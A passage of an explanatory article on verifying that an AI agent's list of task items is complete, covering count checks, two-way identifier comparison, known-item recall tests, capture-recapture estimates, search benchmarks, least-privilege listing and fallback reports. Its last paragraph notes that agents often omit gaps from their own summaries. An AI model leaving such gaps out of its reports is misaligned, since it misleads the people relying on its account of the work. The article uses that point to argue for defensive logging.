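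Rovai's conclusion is probably right, because 2,835 would be an unusual number for a cap. A more direct test is to request the records after the last one. If the server limits each request separately, that request will return more.

### Totals from another route

In Reiche's case, the response also contained the correct number of matches, so comparing that number with the number of datasets received would have revealed the cap. A total obtained another way, such as from a database count or an administrator's dashboard, is even better, as long as it uses the same definition and cutoff as the manifest.

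Matching totals don't show that a list is complete, because extra items can make up for missing ones. The 2020 US census count was about 782,000 people (0.24%) too low, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022). But the Bureau also estimated 18.8 million omissions, meaning people the census did not count correctly. Duplicates and other errors made up 2.2% of the records, and the Bureau had filled in another 3.4% statistically. Out of 323.2 million people, that is about 18.1 million records, nearly enough to offset the omissions. Some of the omitted people may be represented among the filled-in records, so the census did not necessarily miss all 18.8 million.

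Comparing totals by group can reveal errors that don't show in the overall total. The census undercounted Hispanic people by 4.99% and overcounted non-Hispanic White people by 1.64%, and these errors partly cancel out in the national total. For tickets, the groups could be months, departments or statuses.

A group with no items deserves particular attention. Rovai searched the European data portal for datasets with its standard "health" label and found 2,811 in 11 Nordic catalogues. The total didn't show that none came from Finland's national open data portal, which had contributed 2,259 datasets to the European portal. The Finnish portal used its own subject labels, so the filter excluded all of its datasets, although a plain search for "health" found 57.

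### Comparing identifiers in both directions

With a second list, a program can compare individual items. If the manifest contains tickets 101 to 105, and a database export contains tickets 101 to 104 and 106, both totals are five. The comparison has two parts:

- Tickets on the export but not the manifest: 106, which may be missing from the manifest.
- Tickets on the manifest but not the export: 105, which may not belong to the task, or which the export may have missed.

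The comparison needs to run in both directions, because a program that checked only whether every ticket on the manifest was also in the export would pass a manifest containing just ticket 101.

If one system writes a ticket number as "00105" and the other as "105", the program will report the same ticket as both missing and extra. When many mismatches of both kinds suddenly appear, the cause is usually a formatting difference like this.

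The Census Bureau similarly used two methods to check its count. It calculated the population from records such as births and deaths, and it surveyed a sample of households and matched the people it found to census records. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) explains that the first method can't be used to estimate omissions or duplicates because it gives only a total. The survey can be used to estimate both because it matches individual people.

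A two-way comparison still misses any item that both lists lack, and two lists with a shared cause of failure can match perfectly.

### Looking up known items

When no second full list is available, a company can often find a few dozen items that certainly belong to the task and check whether the manifest includes them.

If the manifest has recall r, each item chosen at random from the source set has probability r of being on it, and k such items are all on it with probability rᵏ. The true probability is slightly lower if no item is picked twice, but the difference is small when k is much smaller than the source set. With 59 items and a recall of 0.95, the probability is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. If all 59 are on the manifest, then either its recall is above 95% or something with at most a 5% chance has happened. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*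 (2017) contains the same calculation, which gives 59 measurements for 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

The table shows how often an incomplete manifest would pass. The first row is the 1,340-ticket queue with 1,000 tickets listed.

| Manifest recall | 10 known items | 59 known items | 299 known items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.6% | 5% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 95% | 60% | 5% | Almost never |
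| 99% | 90% | 55% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 74% |

Ten items are usually enough to reveal a gap as large as the one in the ticket queue. But even 299 would probably miss a gap of one ticket in a thousand, so this test is unsuitable when every item matters.

The known items must come from outside the listing, as the auditor's shipping documents do. Items picked from the manifest would always pass, and items from the first page of the same search would be almost as useless. For tickets, better sources include customers' emails, phone records and invoices.

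The test items also have to resemble the whole source set. If the search returned only the 1,000 newest tickets and staff picked 59 that they remembered from the past week, all 59 would probably be on the manifest. A random sample of 59 would have less than a one in ten million chance of passing. The sample should include old tickets, tickets from small departments and tickets of unusual types.

Researchers who review medical literature use this test on their database searches. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* checked three search strategies against the studies included in 105 published reviews and found that they retrieved between 91% and 98%. The paper suggests using about 100 known studies. If a search finds all 100, a recall of 97% or lower is unlikely, since a search with 97% recall would find all of them only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

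Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, recommend collecting the known studies from varied sources before designing the search. Otherwise, someone could adjust the search until it found those particular studies. Only one of the 100 published reviews and one of the 100 review protocols they sampled mentioned the test, so it seems to be rarely used, or at least rarely reported.

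Lagisz and colleagues test a search of a database after excluding known studies that the database doesn't hold. This makes sense for judging the search, but a company should keep a record of such items. If a customer can prove they wrote in but the ticket system has no ticket, the problem lies outside the listing program, and the customer still needs an answer.

### Estimating the total from two lists

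The overlap between two incomplete lists gives an estimate of how many items are on neither. Biologists developed this method to count wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose list A has 900 tickets and list B has 800, with 720 on both. The combined list then has 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 different tickets. The estimate takes three steps:

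1. List B contains 720 of the 900 tickets on list A, or 80%.
2. If being on list A makes a ticket neither more nor less likely to be on list B, then list B should also contain about 80% of all tickets.
3. List B has 800 tickets, so the total is about 800 / 0.8 = 1,000.

The estimated gap is 1,000 − 980 = 20 tickets. Writing n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists, m for the number of shared items and N for the unknown total, the second step is m / n₁ = n₂ / N. Rearranging gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

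N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000.

List A's estimated recall is 900 / 1,000, or 90%. This equals the share of list B's tickets that appear on list A (720 / 800), so the method is a known-item test with list B as the known items.

The overlap m varies by chance, and because the formula divides by m, it comes out too high on average. It also gives no answer when the lists share nothing. Chapman's correction adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end:

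N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

The corrected estimate is right on average if list B is a random draw of n₂ items from all N and n₁ + n₂ is at least N. Under those conditions, the average of 1 / (m + 1) over all possible draws is exactly (N + 1) / ((n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)). Multiplying by (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) gives N + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves N.

For the ticket lists, the correction makes almost no difference, because 901 × 801 / 721 − 1 is 999.97. It matters more for short lists. With lists of 20 and 15 items that share 6, the first formula gives 50 and the corrected one gives 47.

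Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate. It uses the 180 tickets found only on list A and the 80 found only on list B:

variance = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) × 180 × 80 / ((m + 1)² (m + 2)) ≈ 27.7.

The square root is about 5.3, so a rough 95% range for the total is 990 to 1,010, which puts the gap at about 10 to 30 tickets. This range allows for chance but not for wrong assumptions.

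### What the estimate assumes

The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- The source set stays the same while both lists are made.
- Every entry belongs to the source set and appears only once on its list.
- The program correctly identifies which items are on both lists.
- Being on one list doesn't change an item's chance of being on the other.

Matching errors can badly distort the estimate. If formatting differences hide 72 of the 720 shared tickets, the overlap falls to 648 and the estimate rises to 1,111, so the company would look for tickets that don't exist.

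Doerfler and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption, independence, is often difficult to meet. Items that are easy to find tend to be on both lists and hard ones on neither, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) describes this bias as common in human rights work and recalculates its own estimates under different degrees of dependence.

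A company can do the same with its ticket lists. Of the tickets on list A, 720 are also on list B and 180 are not, so the odds of being on list B are 4 to 1. If the lists are independent, the same odds apply to tickets that aren't on list A, so the 80 tickets found only on list B imply that 20 are on neither list. If the odds are three times as high for tickets on list A as for the others, 60 are on neither list. If they are five times as high, 100 are. The company can't tell from the lists alone which figure is right.

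Estimating each group separately removes some of the dependence between lists. Suppose there are 600 billing tickets and 400 technical tickets, and each list independently finds 90% of the billing tickets and 50% of the technical ones. Each list has 740 tickets and they share 586, so the combined estimate is about 934. The separate estimates are 600 and 400, which add up to the true 1,000. The Census Bureau also allows for differences between groups, such as owners and renters. To keep its survey independent of the census, its staff compile a new address list in the sampled areas instead of reusing the census list.

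### Items that neither list can see

Suppose the company also has 300 archived tickets that belong to the task, but both lists come from tools that exclude the archive. The true total is 1,300. List A still has 900 tickets and list B has 800, with 720 in common, so the estimate is still 1,000.

| | Without archived tickets | With 300 archived tickets |
|---|---|---|
| True total | 1,000 | 1,300 |
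| On at least one list | 980 | 980 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Estimated gap | 20 | 20 |
| True gap | 20 | 320 |

The combined list's recall appears to be 98% but is actually about 75%. Longer lists from the same tools would narrow the range around 1,000 and make the wrong answer look more certain. Only a source that includes the archive, or a known item that happens to be archived, would reveal the problem.

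The census survey had this kind of blind spot because it excluded college dormitories. It couldn't detect the serious problems in how the census counted students there. The survey suggested that the census had undercounted women aged 18 to 29, while the estimate from birth and other records, which covered everyone, suggested an overcount. The National Academies consider the survey's exclusion of dormitories the likely reason for the disagreement.

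### A restaurant list with an estimated coverage of 51%

Pitenin compared the Bali list with a second list drawn from Foursquare's open data on places. He first matched venues strictly by name, but the result was unusable because the Foursquare data contained duplicates and outdated entries and the matching missed many shared venues. Pitenin then removed the duplicates, kept only entries updated since 2024, and checked a random sample of 120 unmatched entries by hand, finding that a third of them were on the Bali list.

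After these corrections, about 1,789 of 3,516 Foursquare entries were also among the 4,776 venues. Chapman's formula gives

4,777 × 3,517 / 1,790 − 1 ≈ 9,400,

so the Bali list covered about 51% of the broadest population, meaning every food business that could appear on either list.

The hand check has a large effect on this figure. The one-third implies that strict matching would have found only about 940 shared venues and put the total near 18,000. With a sample of 120, the one-third is also uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, which alone could put the total anywhere from about 8,400 to 10,600.

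Pitenin thinks 9,400 is too high, because some matches probably remain undetected and a recently updated entry can still describe a closed business. But the lists probably aren't independent, since a popular restaurant is more likely than a street stall to appear on both, and that would make the estimate too low.

Pitenin nevertheless defends the narrower population of venues listed on Google under five food-service categories, plus some that the AI assistants named. The study was about what those assistants recommend, and they draw heavily on Google's listings. Most of the Foursquare-only entries were a different kind of business or not a venue at all, such as tiny food stalls, counters inside hotels and a cooking school. The assistants never named any of the stalls.

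Leaving out the missing venues also makes the main finding conservative. Pitenin reports that the assistants never recommended 85.6% of the listed venues. If the roughly 4,600 missing venues exist and the assistants never recommend them either, the share rises to at least 92.6%. Norly, which funded and conducted the study, sells AI-visibility tools to restaurants and hotels. It therefore has an interest in a high figure, but using the narrower population lowers the figure.

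This defense depends on what the list is for. If a health department wanted an agent to check the license of every food business in the area, the stalls would belong in the source set, and 51% coverage would be a serious failure.

### Sampling what the manifest leaves out

Doerfler and colleagues address the independence problem by making one of the lists a random sample, drawn without regard to what is on the other. The other list then doesn't have to be representative. In their example, the first list came from reports of breast cancer recurrence. For the second, reviewers read the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients.

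If a ticket system numbers its tickets in order, a company can use a version of this method without making another list. Say the numbers run from 1 to 10,000 and the manifest contains 1,000 of them. A program draws 500 at random from the other 9,000, and someone opens each ticket and decides whether it belongs to the task. If 10 do, that is 2% of the sample, so the manifest is missing an estimated 180 tickets. With so few found, the 95% range is wide, from about 90 to 330, but the manifest is clearly incomplete.

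The sample can include archived tickets, as long as the system opens them by number. The 10 missing tickets may share a status, department or date that points to why they were missed. The program should count refused requests separately from unused numbers, since a refused request may be for a real ticket.

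## When is a full manifest impossible or not worth its cost?

Nobody can list every standing desk for sale on the web, because no single system holds them all. In other jobs a full list could exist, but the available tools can't produce it, the items change throughout the work, or making the list would expose private records. The table shows what a company can honestly report in each situation.

| Situation | Example | What the report can state |
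|---|---|---|
| No system holds all the items | Every standing desk sold online | The items found and the searches made, with no share of the total |
| The only tool is a ranked search | Contracts in a workplace assistant | What the search returned, not how many items match |
| Items keep arriving and leaving | Open tickets over a week | Coverage at a stated time, plus the changes since |
| Listing needs wider access than the work | Tickets in a restricted department | Coverage of the items the agent may open and, if permitted, the number it may not |

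### Open populations

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for jobs in which an agent has to find a whole set of items on the live web. The agent answers each of its 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, with a table. For one question, the agent must list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, and the reference table has 533 rows. A table counts as complete only if every row and cell matches the reference.

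In the original *WideSearch* paper, the best system completed 5.1% of the tables. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR reports 7%. Ten people who each worked alone on two questions completed 20%.

Scores have risen since then, but models still leave most tables incomplete. OpenRouter's *WideSearch* page compares four models and four search providers. In August 2026, the leading combination, GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search, scored 84.0% on individual cells but completed only 21 of 100 tables. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 22% at about a fifth of the cost. The models saw only excerpts from search results, so agents that open full pages might do better. The comparison did not include newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol.

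The cell score can hide missing rows. It is an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the agent's cells that are right) with recall R (the share of the reference cells that the agent supplied correctly):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

One of OpenRouter's example tasks was to list the abortion clinics that operated in 2024 within 65 miles of a street in Fresno, California. The reference table has six clinics and five columns, or 30 cells. The model found three clinics and got 14 of their 15 cells right. Its precision was 93% and its recall 47%, which gave it an F1 of 62% even though it missed half the clinics. By the same formula, a table with 72% of the rows and no wrong cells would have an F1 of 84%.

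Missing items are a bigger problem than wrong ones in these tests. Wong and colleagues found that recall was well below precision in every part of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report a narrower gap for SearchOS, with 79.7% recall and 83.9% precision. *Table-as-Search* (2026) adds a separate score for whether the agent found the right entities, which is closer to what matters for a manifest.

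### What the reference tables can miss

An annotator made each reference table by searching the web as exhaustively as possible. Wong and colleagues then dropped questions that a model could answer from memory, or that a person could finish in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages. In a study of 100 of the remaining tasks, people took 2.33 hours and consulted 44 pages on average.

Wong and colleagues report that several people checking each other's work can reach nearly 100% success. Their final quality check compares automatic and human scores for one commercial agent's answer. This tests the grading well, but it could reveal a row missing from the reference only if that agent had found that row.

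In *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) dispute the figure of nearly 100%. They argue that annotators without specialist knowledge tend to miss the same items, and that nobody searching the open web can tell when another search would find nothing new. In their example, one annotator concluded that the virtual singer KAF had never hosted a radio show. Another found one short series, and a later audit found several longer ones.

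An incomplete reference also distorts the scores, because a correct row that the annotators missed counts as an error. Some of the 79 tables that OpenRouter counts as incomplete could therefore be better than the reference.

The objection is weaker for questions with a natural boundary. One WideSearch question covers the Ivy League and Australia's Group of Eight, 16 universities in total, a list anyone can check. WideSearch also uses questions whose answers don't change over time. A search for every standing desk on sale has no natural boundary, and its answer keeps changing, so an agent's list of desks would probably be less complete than the lists behind these scores.

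Wu and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a human-made list of answers. For example, an agent might have to check the names of all the models that one author has published on Hugging Face to find the one that produces a particular code, because search engines can't look up the code. GPT-5, one of the two strongest models they tested, succeeded in 27.5% of attempts at tasks that combined seven such searches. The test measures how thoroughly an agent searches, but passing it wouldn't show that a particular list of desks was complete.

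An open population can often be given a boundary. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a search benchmark on a fixed collection of 553 million documents. They accept a set of answers as complete if a document lists all its members or states how many there are, or if the question names a fixed group and someone has checked every member. Otherwise, they search for more candidates and describe the result as a best-effort judgment, not proof.

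A company could likewise replace "all standing desks" with "all standing desks in these 12 retailers' catalogs on December 1". This makes the list finite but narrows the question.

Agents can do well on bounded questions. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 90.1% of 71 CMASS questions exactly right, including 39 whose answer was a set. It scored 70.4% without searching, so memory accounts for much of that result. The researchers also kept only questions whose answers they could verify.

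### Systems that offer only ranked search

A workplace assistant usually ranks a company's documents by relevance instead of listing them all. Glean's *Limits and exhaustive retrieval best practices* recommends its assistant's search for users who want ranked results. For those who need every matching record, such as every open ticket in a project, it recommends a connector tool that queries Jira or another source system directly.

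The connector tools also limit the number of tool calls per run and the size of each response. Glean recommends fewer, broader queries when an agent runs out of calls, but broader queries are more likely to exceed the size limit. Some tools avoid this conflict by providing a link to download the full result.

Microsoft lists as a known issue that Microsoft 365 Copilot agents don't support requests for lists based on custom fields. For example, an agent doesn't support "Get a list of ServiceNow tickets assigned to me" when the connection doesn't link the "Assigned To" field to one of Copilot's standard labels. There is no workaround, although an agent can still find items by title or description.

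Developers can also call Copilot's retrieval interface from their own programs. Microsoft says that the results come in no particular order and recommends against lowering the maximum number of results unless there is a strict need to save space. It also says that if a filter contains a syntax error, the interface runs the query without the filter. A request for 2025 contracts could then return contracts from other years and, because the number of results is limited, leave out some from 2025.

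The index behind the search may leave out whole categories. Copilot's retrieval interface can't search Exchange email or Teams messages, although Copilot itself can use them, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Running Copilot Retrieval Searches with the Microsoft Graph PowerShell SDK* (2026). Copilot's ServiceNow connector used to leave out inactive tickets, according to Microsoft's *Ticket Status updates more frequently in ServiceNow Tickets Copilot Connector* (2025).

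An agent with only such a tool can truthfully report "the search returned 25 contracts". It can find more by rewording the query, but it can't tell how many it has missed.

### Populations that change throughout the work

For a live ticket queue, a cutoff and a log of later changes replace a single fixed list. Similarly, the 228 tables in *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean benchmark, carry an "as-of" date and need periodic rechecking because their information can change.

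The log can also be checked against a count of open tickets. Suppose 1,340 tickets are open at 9:00, and by 17:00 the log shows 85 more opened and 60 closed. The queue should then hold 1,340 + 85 − 60 = 1,365 tickets. If the ticket system counts 1,380, the log is wrong by at least 15 changes. A matching count is weaker evidence that the log is right, since errors can cancel out.

Without a log, the company can only compare lists made at different times. A ticket opened at 10:00 and closed at noon would appear on neither the 9:00 list nor the 17:00 one. More frequent lists miss fewer tickets, but the report should still mention that short-lived ones may be missing.

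Some jobs never finish, such as an agent's categorizing of tickets as they arrive. These jobs have no final total, but the company can still make a claim with a cutoff time, such as "every ticket created before 16:00 had a category by 17:00".

### When listing needs more access than the task

An administrator's login can give access to tickets that the support team can't see. But giving an agent that login would conflict with least privilege, the security principle that a person or program should have only the access needed for its task. The agent could then read legal and personnel records when its task is only to sort complaints about deliveries.

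Even ordinary retrieval can require broad permissions. According to CData's *CopilotRetrieval*, an app that uses Copilot's retrieval interface needs at least the Files.Read.All and Sites.Read.All permissions, which it uses on behalf of a signed-in user. An agent meant to search one folder may therefore run through an app that can read every file the user can open.

It is usually better to separate the listing from the work. An administrator runs the listing program using a login with broad access and exports only the identifiers, while the agent keeps its limited login. If 60 of the 1,340 tickets belong to the legal department, the agent can process 1,280 and report the other 60 as restricted, so that the legal department can handle them.

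Identifiers can reveal private information too. A file path such as "Layoffs/Spring/Berlin.docx" reveals a lot even without the document's contents, so the administrator may need to replace paths with random codes and keep the key that matches codes to paths.

A count alone can also be sensitive. Atlassian warns in *Rovo Chat Displays Incorrect Jira Issue Count in Smart Links* about links from its AI assistant that show a stored count of issues. For up to six minutes after an administrator removes someone's access, that person might still infer from the count that restricted issues exist.

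If the existence of the 60 tickets is confidential, the administrator keeps the full total and the agent shouldn't receive the number of restricted tickets. The agent can report that it processed all 1,280 tickets open to the support team and did not cover restricted ones. This claim is narrower, but it is still true and checkable.

Leaving content out of a manifest doesn't protect privacy when the items are selected by their content. For example, a list of employees who wrote to personnel about a medical condition reveals the condition even if it contains only names. In that case, the team that already has access should select the items and may have to do the work as well.

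### Comparing the cost with the harm

Listing the items in an ordinary source system takes few requests, such as the 34 needed for the 2025 tickets. Staff time is the larger burden, because someone has to define the population, arrange access and check the result.

A full list is worth making when

p × m × h > C,

where p is the chance that the agent's own list has a gap, m is the number of items in that gap, h is the average harm from missing one and C is the cost of the independent list. The table uses invented figures for two jobs, each with a possible gap of 340 items and a listing cost of $300.

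| Job | Harm per missed item | Harm if the gap exists | Expected harm at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize common complaints | $0.10 | $34 | $3.40 |
| Notify buyers of a heater that can catch fire | $100 | $34,000 | $3,400 |

For the heater recall, the list is worth its cost if the chance of a gap is above about 0.9%. The $100 could be the average loss from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire that causes $100,000 of damage. When missing a buyer could lead to a death, a company shouldn't rely on such an average and should list every buyer, even if a gap seems unlikely.

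For the complaint summary, the full list isn't worth $300. The missing tickets could still distort the summary if they all came from the same months, so the agent should at least report the dates it covered.

Paying for more searching on the open web can make a complete manifest more likely, but it can't guarantee one. In OpenRouter's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity, raising the search budget from one turn to 25 increased the cost per question from $0.26 to $0.83 and the number of complete tables from 13 to 21 per 100. Each additional complete table therefore cost about $7, far less than two hours of a person's time would cost.

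More spending doesn't always help, though. With OpenAI's own search, going from five turns to 25 left the share of complete tables about the same, at 17% and 16% respectively. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) also gave a search agent a browser, which nearly quadrupled the model cost on WideSearch. It scored 66.0%, compared with an average of 65.8% for agents that only searched.

A quick web search isn't enough for a list like the one in the clinic search. Someone who relied on the three-clinic table might travel much farther than necessary, or arrive on a Saturday at a clinic that the table wrongly showed as open. Looking for official licensing records and phoning each clinic would be worth the effort for such a list.

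### The fallback report

When a full list is unavailable, the report should state what the agent searched, which limits applied and what remains unknown. For a clinic search, with invented details, it might read:

> On December 1, 2026, the agent ran 25 web searches in English for clinics that operated in 2024 within 65 miles of the address. It read only search excerpts and stopped at its search limit. It confirmed four clinics and excluded one that had closed during 2024. It could not determine whether two others qualified. It did not check licensing records. The number of clinics it missed is unknown.

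The two undecided clinics need their own category because, under the CMASS rules, a failed search does not justify including or excluding a candidate. If an agent dropped both, the list would look more certain than the evidence supports.

A partial manifest is somewhat more reassuring if the agent stopped because its last ten searches found nothing new than if it stopped because it reached its limit. But ten similar searches can all miss the same clinic.

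The report shouldn't turn its counts into a coverage rate. Four confirmed clinics out of seven candidates is 57%, but that figure doesn't measure the share of all clinics found. If the company has a two-list estimate, it can include the estimate and the assumptions behind it.

Ordinary code should copy the searches, limits and errors from the logs into the report, since agents often omit gaps from their own summaries. The result file also needs a field that marks the list as partial, for programs that don't read the report.
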